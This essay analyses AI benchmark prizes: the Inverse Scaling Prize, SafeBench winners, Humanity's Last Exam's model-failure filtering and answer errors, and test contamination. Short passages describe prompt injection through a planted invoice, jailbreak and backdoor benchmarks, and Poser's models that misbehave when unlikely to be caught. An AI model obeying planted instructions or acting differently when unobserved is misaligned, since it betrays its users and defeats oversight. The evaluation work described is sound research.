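Each prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a question. In all the examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could get every one right by using only the result. The final question is the first in which a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Small models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Larger ones, starting at around 10²² training calculations, scored below 50% because they had picked up the wrong rule from the examples. The image model that learned to call any animal on grass a cow made a similar mistake.

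Some readers objected when the organisers announced this prize. They said that the ten examples fit both rules, so a model that follows the simpler one has not clearly done anything wrong, and that anyone could write many more tasks of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues reply that people often use a few examples to show a model what they want, and that nobody can choose examples that rule out every accidental pattern. Their reply seems right for a test of robustness. The question asks whether the decision was correct, and the human checkers all gave the intended answer.

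Modus Tollens is a weaker dataset. It tests a standard form of argument, such as "If John has a pet, then he has a dog. John doesn't have a dog. Therefore, John doesn't have a pet." The model has to say whether the conclusion is correct, and the right answer is yes. Across most model families, the smaller models scored close to 100% and the larger ones close to 0%.

This apparent failure is hard to interpret because the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". A model can get full marks by always answering "Yes", or none by always answering "No", without following the argument. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the models reasoned badly or their preferred answer changed. Adding invalid arguments, for which the right answer is "No", would have fixed this. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. The dataset still passed the human check with 98.8% agreement because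 the checkers looked at answers individually, and each answer was right.

Results on a winning dataset can also depend on incidental formatting. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it. One reader reported that a newer OpenAI model did this correctly once the last sentence began with a lower-case letter, as in the solved examples. Reviewers were supposed to catch such problems under the coverage criterion, but they can try only a limited number of variations.

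### What happened when models got larger

Most of the trends did not hold in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again as the models grew, and on one they rose throughout. The other four still showed inverse scaling. A first version of this work, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, appeared in 2022, the year of the contest.

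OpenAI also shared some results for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The table puts them next to the PaLM trends:

| Task | What the model has to do | Trend on PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the result | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation after misleading examples | Rises | Nearly perfect |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | Falls, then rises | Nearly perfect |
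| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Falls | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Falls | Mixed |
| Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase with a different word | Falls, then rises | Worse than guessing |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | Falls | Not reported |
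| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Copy an instruction without obeying it | Falls | Not reported |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task with a different answer. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, so it does worse than guessing. A large model can tell the two tasks apart. For example, a question in NeQA asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A model that knows about beagles but misses the "not" will choose "dog" with confidence.

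On this account, the small models scored 50% because they were guessing between two options, so their higher scores did not reflect greater ability. McKenzie and colleagues find this plausible for the tasks with a distractor or misleading examples. They are less sure about tasks such as Memo Trap, where a model has to override something it has memorised, since larger models memorise more.

Even a rising score can be poor. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model did about as badly as the smallest, or worse. On NeQA, even the best result was close to guessing. But when Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the four remaining tasks no longer showed inverse scaling. When they also had the models reason step by step, PaLM models of every size did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens.

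The contest rewarded datasets on which larger models did worse, but that trend held only for the models available in 2022 and reversed when a larger model arrived. McKenzie and colleagues count the reversal among the contest's results, since the datasets helped researchers discover it. That is reasonable for a scientific contest meant to learn how language models work, but the reversal would be of little use to a funder who wanted a test that stayed hard.

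Some of the data are still useful. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used nine of the tasks to test whether models do worse when they reason for longer. Most models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra however long they reasoned, so those two tasks no longer distinguish between them. Every model improved with longer reasoning on Resisting Correction. Results varied more on Memo Trap and Redefine, which suggests that these two tasks kept some value as tests for almost three years.

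*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Hindsight Neglect, with the original graph, to explain inverse scaling. A reader could conclude that current models fail the task, although GPT-4 had solved it three years earlier. When results on a dataset change this much, its maintainers need to say so where people download it.

Other researchers now look for inverse scaling in tests that already exist. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searched 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the large ones 41.5%. Some of this gap arises because the search selected problems on which small models did better. But searching existing benchmarks costs far less than running a contest, so a funder could try it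 first to see whether anyone needs new data.

### A prize for ideas alone

The Center for AI Safety also announced a competition in 2022 that required much less from entrants. They could submit a short written idea for a safety benchmark without a dataset or code, although the organisers said some testing would help the judges. Individual prizes were $50,000 to $100,000, and would total between $100,000 and $500,000 depending on the quality of the entries.

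Writing up an idea takes little time, so a contest like this can attract people who could never spend months building a dataset for a small chance of a prize. But judges can't tell from a description whether a benchmark will work. WILDS, for example, had to test its realistic shifts to find out which ones reduced accuracy. A prize for the idea would have gone out before anyone knew this and left somebody else to pay for building the dataset.

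The organisers cancelled the competition, so nobody found out how well the format worked. They had probably lost their funding, which was to come through the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The timing fits this explanation, but public accounts of the decision are second-hand.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had also relied on the Future Fund, and FTX collapsed about two weeks after the contest's final deadline. McKenzie and colleagues thank a different foundation, Open Philanthropy, for funding the prizes. Prize entrants therefore also risk the money disappearing before they are paid. A funder can remove that risk by setting the money aside before the contest opens.

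### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety tried again with SafeBench, which ran from March 2024 to February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided the $250,000. This time the organisers wanted finished work. The announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, asked for either a published paper or a thorough write-up with source code, and ruled out benchmarks released before the competition opened. Entrants had to make their code and data public, with exceptions decided case by case for benchmarks on dangerous capabilities.

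The four categories were the same as in 2022:

- robustness;
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour;
- alignment, or building models that pursue human values that are hard to specify;
- safety applications, which use machine learning to reduce wider risks.

*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public list of competitions, gives six judging criteria. A benchmark should clearly assess safety, reward beneficial progress, give fine-grained scores, be easy to evaluate, be suitably difficult and come with code. Unlike the Inverse Scaling rubric, the list has no separate criterion for whether someone else could rebuild the dataset and get the same result. With the code and data public, other researchers can at least repeat the original test.

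The organisers awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Robustness attracted the most entries, according to an unofficial copy of the Center for AI Safety's results page, but only two of the eight winners are plainly robustness datasets. AgentDojo ($50,000) tests whether attackers can take control of AI agents, and JailBreakV ($20,000) tests whether models that accept images keep to their safeguards. A third winner, BackdoorLLM ($50,000), counts under a broad definition of robustness. It covers models that someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger makes them misbehave.

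Three winners measure skills that somebody could misuse. Cybench ($50,000) has 40 hacking challenges from competitions for security professionals. CVE-Bench ($20,000) tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. BioLP-bench ($20,000) tests whether models can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols. The last two winners are harder to classify. The Situational Awareness Dataset ($20,000) has over 13,000 questions about what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Poser ($20,000) consists of 324 pairs of models, one well behaved and one that misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught, and tests whether researchers can tell them apart by examining their internals.

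Cybench does not seem to meet SafeBench's requirement to separate safety from capability, since a model that scores higher on it is better at hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* emphasises instead that the first-prize winners apply to the most advanced models and are relevant to current safety problems. Cybench makes sense as a diagnostic test, but nobody should treat a rising score as progress in safety. By this count, $90,000 went to tests of risky skills and $70,000 to the two clear robustness datasets. A funder who wants robustness data should ask for it specifically in the call for entries rather than list it as one of four categories.

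### Why AgentDojo measures two things

AgentDojo is the most instructive example for designers of robustness datasets. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant built it to test agents that use software tools on information from untrustworthy sources. For instance, an agent that pays bills might open an invoice in which a stranger has written instructions for the agent. The benchmark has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests.

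Invariant (2025) describes two measures. Utility is whether the agent completes the user's task. Security is whether the attacker achieves his goal, such as obtaining private information. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and the attacker succeeds in 15 of 100 attempts. A second agent refuses to open any document, so it completes none of the tasks but has a perfect security score because the attacker never succeeds.

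The image models trained to resist pixel attacks had a milder form of this problem, since they lost accuracy on ordinary images. A prize that rewards only resistance to attack encourages entrants to build systems that also resist legitimate use. Measuring utility as well would reveal this loss of usefulness. The two scores should stay separate, because a combined score could let a large gain in one hide a loss in the other.

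### Would people have built the winners anyway?

SafeBench's rules made it easy to win with work that was already under way. The rule against earlier releases did not exclude benchmarks that had been started earlier but not released. A team that began a benchmark in 2023 and published it in April 2024 could enter the finished paper with almost no extra work.

Two first-prize winners, *Cybench* and AgentDojo, do not seem to have depended on the competition. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was public well before the deadline. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, it came out of a collaboration between two existing Stanford research centres, and Andy Zhang, who led much of the work, says the aim was to make something other people would adopt. AgentDojo appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2024, and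 Invariant presents it as part of a joint research programme with ETH Zurich. However, both teams released their work after the competition opened, and the chance of winning $50,000 may have encouraged them to finish or polish it.

The SafeBench prizes were also probably too small to pay for much of the work. Split equally, Cybench's prize would give each of its 27 authors about $1,850. Averaged over the nearly 100 entries, the prizes came to around $2,500 per entry, which would not cover many weeks of one researcher's time. Universities, companies and existing grants must have paid for most of the winning work.

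A prize can still affect a benchmark after its release by drawing attention to good work. SafeBench's public-data rule may also have persuaded some teams to publish material they would otherwise have kept private. But Cybench's best-known users, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic, were already using it when the Center for AI Safety announced the award, so the prize's publicity does not explain their use of it.

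The Inverse Scaling Prize probably caused more new work, even though it paid less than a quarter as much. Few people were building the kind of dataset it rewarded on purpose, and the datasets were small enough to make from scratch before the deadline. Feedback between rounds led directly to better versions of two of them, and partway through the second round the organisers published a list of untested ideas for entrants to try. Some of this work would have happened without the prize. Researchers had already come across inverse scaling by accident, for example in TruthfulQA, where larger models repeated more misconceptions. The NeQA entry also became a conference paper, and publication is a reward that researchers can get without a prize.

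People will build robustness datasets for little more than credit. *Shift happens*, the page for a 2022 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, invited volunteers to contribute new tests for ImageNet models. Of all these contests, it came closest to being a call solely for robustness datasets. Its main category was photographs with ImageNet labels taken under different conditions, and it especially encouraged shifts that mattered in practice. Contributors could become co-authors of a paper on the whole collection, and the organisers supplied a ready-made citation for each dataset. The only financial rewards were up to five free conference registrations.

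The workshop also sensibly reviewed proposals before requiring finished datasets. Contributors submitted a proposal by 3 June, heard by 13 June whether it was accepted, and had until 1 July to deliver the data, so they could wait for a decision before doing most of the work. Eighteen days is enough to label photographs from an existing source but not to collect many new ones, so volunteers had good reason to propose whatever was easiest. All the accepted datasets went into one open-source package with a shared harness, so users did not have to install each one separately.

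Money seems to matter more when the work is tedious, expensive or of little use to an academic career. Labelling thousands of items and correcting errors years later are examples, and neither SafeBench nor the Inverse Scaling Prize paid specifically for them. Failure-finding contests can collect a lot of raw material for little prize money. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the challenge's 320 participants, competing for $5,000, submitted 42,329 attempts to make models fail, and that the resulting benchmark includes work from 307 contributors.

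To measure additionality properly, a funder would have to collect evidence during the contest. Entrants could state when they began, who else was paying them and what they would do if they lost. They have a reason to exaggerate the prize's importance, so the funder should also check what happened to the losing entries a year later. If most were released anyway, at about the same quality, the prize mainly rewarded work that others had paid for.

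### How much use are the winners now?

Cybench has the best record of use among the SafeBench winners because the two government institutes and Anthropic have used it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page also lists results for eight models on each of the 40 tasks, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Researchers can use such data to study the test itself, for instance to find tasks that every model solves. AgentDojo's developers report strong interest from other researchers, though they have an incentive to say so.

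A widely used benchmark can still become too easy. Cybench has 40 tasks, so once a model solves 38 of them, only two remain on which another model could do better. Partial credit helps distinguish weak models, but not models that finish every step. The tasks are also public, as SafeBench required by default. Cybench will therefore stop being useful for ranking the best models sooner than a larger test with private questions would, but it can still show that a weaker or cheaper model has reached a dangerous level of skill.

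AgentDojo is better prepared for this because it is designed to accept new tasks, attacks and defences. In 2025 the competition's organisers said that even its basic tasks were very difficult for agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and a score on the original 97 tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would cope with an attack designed for it today. Somebody has to write the new attacks, run them on current models and publish the results, but SafeBench paid its winners only once, in 2025, for what they had already built.

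## Does paying for questions that models fail yield hard questions or wrong ones?

A funder who worries that a benchmark will soon be too easy can pay only for questions that today's models get wrong, which is called filtering by model failure. The organiser runs a few models on each submission, compares their answers with the contributor's, and rejects questions that the models get right. The check is automatic, costs little compared with an expert's time, and guarantees that the finished test is hard, at least for the models used as the filter.

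But a model also "fails" a question when the official answer is wrong. For example, the right answer to the earlier question about the baker's leftover rolls is 66. If a contributor mistakenly records 56, every good model will be marked wrong. The filter can't distinguish this error from a hard question, so it keeps the question.

### How filtering multiplies errors

Suppose, for illustration, that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them have wrong answers, and the models fail all 50 of those. If the models also fail half of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 525 questions, of which 50, or about 10%, are wrong. If better models fail only 10% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 95 sound questions and the same 50 wrong ones, so about 34% are wrong.

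In general, if a share e of the submissions have wrong answers and the models fail a share f of the sound ones:

error share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)f)

| Share of sound questions that models fail (f) | Wrong after filtering, if 5% were wrong before | Wrong after filtering, if 1% were wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 34% | 9% |
| 2% | 72% | 34% |

The share of questions with wrong answer keys grows as models improve, even if contributors are as careful as before. With very strong models, even contributors who are right 99% of the time can produce a test with a third of its answer key wrong.

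The formula assumes that models fail every question whose answer key is wrong, but they will sometimes match the key, by luck on a multiple-choice question or because they make the same mistake as the contributor. This lowers the error share a little. The formula also treats e as fixed, which probably understates the error share. A contributor who can't beat the models with a sound question may keep changing it until they fail, and each change could introduce a mistake or an ambiguity.

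*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) offers a rough test of the formula. Contributors read a short passage and wrote a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, trying to make a live model choose the wrong one of these three labels. Other people then checked the contributors' labels. In the first round, about 30% of all statements seemed to fool the model, and the checkers confirmed that 18% of all statements did. In the second round, against a stronger model, the figures were 17% and 8%.

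Unconfirmed statements therefore stayed at around a tenth of everything people wrote, while confirmed failures fell by more than half. As a result, the unconfirmed share of apparent failures rose from 38% to 51%. This is the pattern the formula predicts, although the share is not quite an error rate, because some unconfirmed statements may have been correct but too hard for the checkers.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

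Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-documented case of a prize for questions that models fail. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it to test expert knowledge, not robustness, but a robustness prize with the same rule would also have to separate hard questions from wrong ones.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees.

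Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. All of the models had to fail a short-answer question, but one was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. GPT-4o marked each response by comparing it with the contributor's own answer, so this stage could not catch a mistake in that answer.

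Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions beat the models. If the contributor's answer was wrong in 3% of attempts, there would be 2,100 wrong questions, or 16% of the 13,000. At 5%, the share would be 27%. These figures are rough because one question could account for several attempts, but errors could become common without contributors being especially careless.

Human reviewers had to remove the errors, and they had little time to do it. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews from people with a graduate degree in the field, and the instructions put the average review at three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but they did not have to verify it if solving the question would take more than five minutes. A second round of review then chose the best questions. *A benchmark of expert-level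 academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the reviews cut the 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates. The public set has 2,500 questions.

In five minutes, a reviewer can spot a vague or off-topic question but can't solve a graduate-level problem to check the official answer. The questions that reached review were also the ones most likely to have wrong official answers, because they had been selected for models failing them.

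The organisers knew about this limitation. After releasing the dataset, they opened a bounty for reports of major errors, and they hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search.

### How many of the answers are wrong?

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that published research conflicted with the official answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse examined 321 questions using both independent experts and its literature-search agent, Crow. The literature supported about half of the official answers, and for another 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

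The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set. FutureHouse lists 149 questions in the set, a little under half of the 321.

FutureHouse stood to gain from the result, since an audit that finds many errors advertises the tool that helped find them. But Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* describes FutureHouse as a nonprofit, so its interest is less directly commercial than that of a company selling the tool. Using outside experts also makes the finding more credible than one from Crow alone.

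An answer that conflicts with published research may still be right. HLE's organisers deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, some of them unpublished, and a reviewer who searches the literature may find only the older view. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer but that the other reviewers had missed.

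The organisers therefore checked the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, using several experts per question and letting the contributor reply. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Much of the dispute over HLE's error rate is thus about how many experts must object and whether the contributor can reply.

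Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They audited 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults across the dataset, and then audited another 300. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Even a 15.4% rate would mean about 385 disputed questions.

The largest recheck, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), reviewed all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because the reviewers could not settle whether the question and answer were valid. More than 668 of the original questions were usable, since many revisions corrected the contributor's written explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Questions were also often marked uncertain because the team lacked the expertise to judge them.

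The change in model scores is a better guide to how many revisions mattered. On text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On the full text-only set it gained 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the revised ones make up roughly 10/38, or 26%, of the set. Scores from most of the other models give a similar figure. Some of these revisions only repaired notation, but where the official answer was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

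Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, including its Qwen team, and the models they tested included two Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, about the same as its rivals, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it. A more serious concern is that the reviewers used AI models to help find mistakes and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the AI models sometimes persuaded them to replace a right answer with a wrong one, tested models would gain points for giving that wrong answer.

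The errors distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the top three, in that order, before and after the revision, and the order below them changed only where the revision broke a tie. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. HLE could therefore still show which of these models was stronger, but it made them all look further from expert level than they were.

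### The pull towards trick questions

A question can have a defensible answer and still be a poor test. One of FutureHouse's examples asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid in bulk, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. A model that names a gas found in the atmosphere gives the more sensible answer, but the filter counts this as a failure.

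An HLE question about computing has a similar problem. Text generation can be sped up by having a small language model propose the next words and the main model accept or reject them. The question asked how often the main model would accept the proposals if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because hardware can round numbers slightly differently when proposing words than when checking them. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is what the theory gives. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the question is about theory or real computers, and a contributor paid to defeat models has an incentive to leave that unclear.

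The reward can also favour poor presentation. HLE instructed reviewers to fix mathematical formatting where they could, noting that models often answered correctly afterwards. Turning an image into text often helped them too. A contributor who presents a question clearly may therefore lose the chance of a prize. The organisers tried to counter this with a second-round rubric that gave a low score to easy questions that models happened to get wrong. But reviewers had to spot such questions one at a time, while the model filter favoured them automatically.

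The funder of a robustness dataset might want to test how models handle bad formatting. In that case, the builder should add the bad formatting deliberately and use clean copies of the questions as the control set.

### Hard for which model?

The filter for ImageNet-A was essentially one model design. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of 200 kinds of object and discarded those that ResNet-50, a standard image model, classified correctly. They then removed unclear photographs by hand. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored only about 2% on the 7,500 images they kept, so the photographs were hard for more than just ResNet-50.

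Two years later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from images and captions from the internet. CLIP and ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. On ObjectNet, which nobody had filtered with a model, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%.

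The ObjectNet result suggests that CLIP really was much more robust than ResNet-101. But CLIP led by 40 points on ObjectNet and 74 on ImageNet-A, and the filter probably explains part of the difference, since ImageNet-A's builders had selected photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified. A funder who looked only at ImageNet-A would have overestimated CLIP's advantage.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering existing language tests with 18 different models in turn. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models under test depended heavily on which model had served as the filter. Filtering also disproportionately selected items on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and a similar reading test,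 the model that people had written questions to fool lost more accuracy than the others.

Chance also plays a part, because a model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If a model gets each of 1,000 questions right 90% of the time, at random, a filter that runs it once will keep the 100 or so questions it missed. On a second run, the model will get about 90 of those right, so the apparent weakness disappears. HLE shows a small effect of this kind. GPT-4o helped to filter the questions but still scored 2.7% on the finished test, and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design" and warn against treating small gains near zero as progress.

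*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an online platform where people write questions to fool a live model, other people check them, and the organisers start a new round when a better model is available. This is a reasonable way to keep a test hard as models improve. But each round's questions are aimed at a different model, so a drop in scores between rounds doesn't mean that models have become worse. The error formula also implies that each round against a stronger model needs more careful checking than the last.

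### Better ways to use the filter

Using several models as the filter reduces the bias against any one of them. HLE's results are weak evidence for this. Grok 2, which was not in the filter, scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o, which was, but nobody knows how the two would have compared on unfiltered questions.

If a question has to defeat every model, adding models makes errors more common among the questions that pass. Suppose, again with 5% of submissions wrong, that one model fails 30% of the sound questions but only 10% defeat all four models in the filter. The error share rises from 15% with one model to 34% with four, because the extra models remove sound questions and leave the wrong ones. Keeping questions that defeat most of the models would be a less strict filter. The organisers can also reserve some models for a later check, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with its private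 ones.

Careful label checks are the most direct remedy for wrong answers. If 5% of submissions have wrong answers and models fail 10% of the sound ones, checkers would have to catch 90% of the wrong answers to bring the final error share down to 5%. If models fail only 2% of the sound ones, checkers would have to catch 98%, which few five-minute reviews will do. Adversarial NLI suggests that a funder should expect to lose a large part of the apparent model failures at this stage and should budget for that loss.

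If the checkers are equally good at either stage, the same wrong answers get through whether labels are checked before or after filtering. Checking first costs more, because all 1,000 submissions in the example have to be examined instead of the 145 that defeat the models. For the extra money, the funder gets a stock of verified questions that can go through a new filter when models improve. Checking first also removes the temptation to treat a strange answer as a deep one just because every model missed it. A cheaper compromise is to check a random sample before filtering, which shows how careful the contributors are, and then check every question that survives.

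Experts should start by checking questions where several models independently agree on an answer that differs from the official one. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. GPT-5.2 had apparently been confident in many answers that the original key marked wrong. An expert still has to settle each answer without simply adopting the models' view, or the test will reward agreement with them.

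A funder can also pay for correctness. The Center for AI Safety's terms for the HLE prizes required entrants to guarantee that a question was their own work and that they owned the rights to it, but not that the answer was right. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an hour of expert checking for each of the 2,500 public questions would have cost $250,000, half of what the organisers offered in prizes.

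*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of graduate-level science questions, paid question writers bonuses when other experts reached the same answer and when skilled people from other fields, with web access, did not. Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised, and non-experts answered 34% correctly. There was no comparison group without bonuses, so the effect of the payments is unknown. A 74% success rate also leaves many questions that a second expert did not confirm. But the bonus for expert agreement gave writers a reason to make their questions clear, and HLE's filter offered no such reward.

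Finally, the funder should keep a random sample of questions taken before filtering, with verified answers. Suppose contributors write 5,000 sound renumbered maths problems and the filter keeps the 500 that a group of models failed. A new model might score 20% on those 500 but 92% on a random sample of the original 5,000. The filtered set is useful for studying the failures, but only the random sample shows how often they happen. HLE's public set contains only questions that passed the filter, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a model would fail the questions experts normally ask.

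## How does test data reach the models under test, and how can it be kept from them?

Even a question with a carefully checked answer stops measuring a model's ability once the answer has reached the model. Suppose a developer's training data includes a website with the question about the baker (18 boxes of 12 rolls, 150 sold) and its answer. A model trained on that data can memorize "66" and answer correctly without doing the arithmetic. Researchers call it contamination when test items or their answers reach a model before the test.

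In an ordinary benchmark, contamination inflates the score. In a robustness dataset, it can push the result either way. If a model has memorised a random share m of the items and would get a share a of the others right:

measured accuracy = m + (1 − m)a

If a model would score 80% on ordinary items and 72% on shifted ones without having memorised any, its true drop is 8 points. If it has memorised a fifth of the ordinary items, it scores 84% on them and the drop grows to 12 points, so the model looks more fragile than it is. If it has memorised a fifth of the shifted items instead, it scores 77.6% on those and the drop shrinks to 2.4 points. Builders often use a well-known public test as the control set and write new shifted items, which makes an overstated drop more likely. MGSM-Pro does this, so the fall in GPT-4.1's score on questions with changed numbers may be overstated.

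### How the answers get out

In the simplest case, builders post datasets on public sites, and developers copy the test files when they gather training text from the same sites. The files end up in the training data unless someone filters them out, even if the developer doesn't intend or notice it.

Withholding the test file doesn't help if the items came from public material. *SWE-bench* (2023), which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, is the standard example. It started from 100 of the most downloaded Python packages and selected code changes that resolved a reported problem and had been accepted by the maintainers. The report became the question and the programmer's change became the reference answer. Both were already on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share their code. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity,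 later funded a prize to get round this problem. He pointed out that most models train heavily on the same GitHub projects, so contamination was likely even if nobody had published the test.

Answers also spread through discussion. Papers include sample questions, forum users argue about the official answers, and software projects describe each fix in their release notes. This text may never mention the benchmark, which makes it hard to filter.

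To run a private test on a model hosted on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, which gives the developer a copy. The developer doesn't get the answers, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but an outsider can't easily check that it has complied.

Agents can also find answers during the test. In SWE-bench, an agent works inside a copy of the software project, and an ordinary copy includes the project's later history, with the human fix in it. When the research institute Epoch AI runs a screened version of the test, it deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Blocking internet access is harder for a robustness dataset that tests how agents cope with misleading web pages. The builder of such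 a dataset needs a simulated web, or at least a list of blocked sites.

### How to tell whether a model has seen the test

A canary string is a long random string that a builder puts in every file of a dataset. Developers can search their training data for it and delete whatever contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the string, which it could hardly do by chance. Both methods miss test data that appears without the string, such as a stripped copy, a translation, or a forum post that explains one answer. The bug reports behind SWE-bench, for example, were on GitHub for years before the benchmark's builders could have added a string. A model that completes the string may also never have seen the test items, because it may have learned the string from a page that quotes it without them.

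Asking a model to reproduce the items is more direct. The evaluator supplies part of a question, or only its label, and checks whether the model produces the rest word for word. A match is stronger evidence that the model has seen the item when the text is long and unusual, because the model is less likely to have guessed it. A failed attempt is very weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the item, since a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it.

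The remaining method compares scores on old items with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the English test from which MGSM took its questions, using more than 1,000 new human-written problems called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned higher probability to the original wording tended to drop more, which suggests memorization. The strongest models of the time dropped little.

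Rearranging the formula above shows why a small loss doesn't clear a strong model:

m = (old score − fresh score) / (1 − fresh score)

A model that scores 68% on old problems and 60% on fresh ones has in effect memorised 20% of the old set. But a model that scores 96% on fresh problems would score only 98% on the old ones even if it had memorised half of them. With about 1,200 problems in each set, that 2-point gap is not much more than the margin of error, so the comparison works best on tests where models still get many problems wrong.

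Later work has used problems published on a known date. *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths competition problems as soon as the organisers released them, and found strong signs that models had already seen the questions from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest. Even a new contest can contain familiar material, because the problem-setters sometimes reuse ideas that are already online.

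The SWE-bench paper also compared problems by date and reported that older ones were no easier for models than recent ones. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites it and two other works as arguments that contamination has only a limited effect on SWE-bench. But the date comparison can miss contamination if all the problems were already public when a developer collected its training data, because the model could have seen old and recent ones equally often. The models of 2023 also solved only a few per cent of the problems, so there were few successes that memorisation could have explained.

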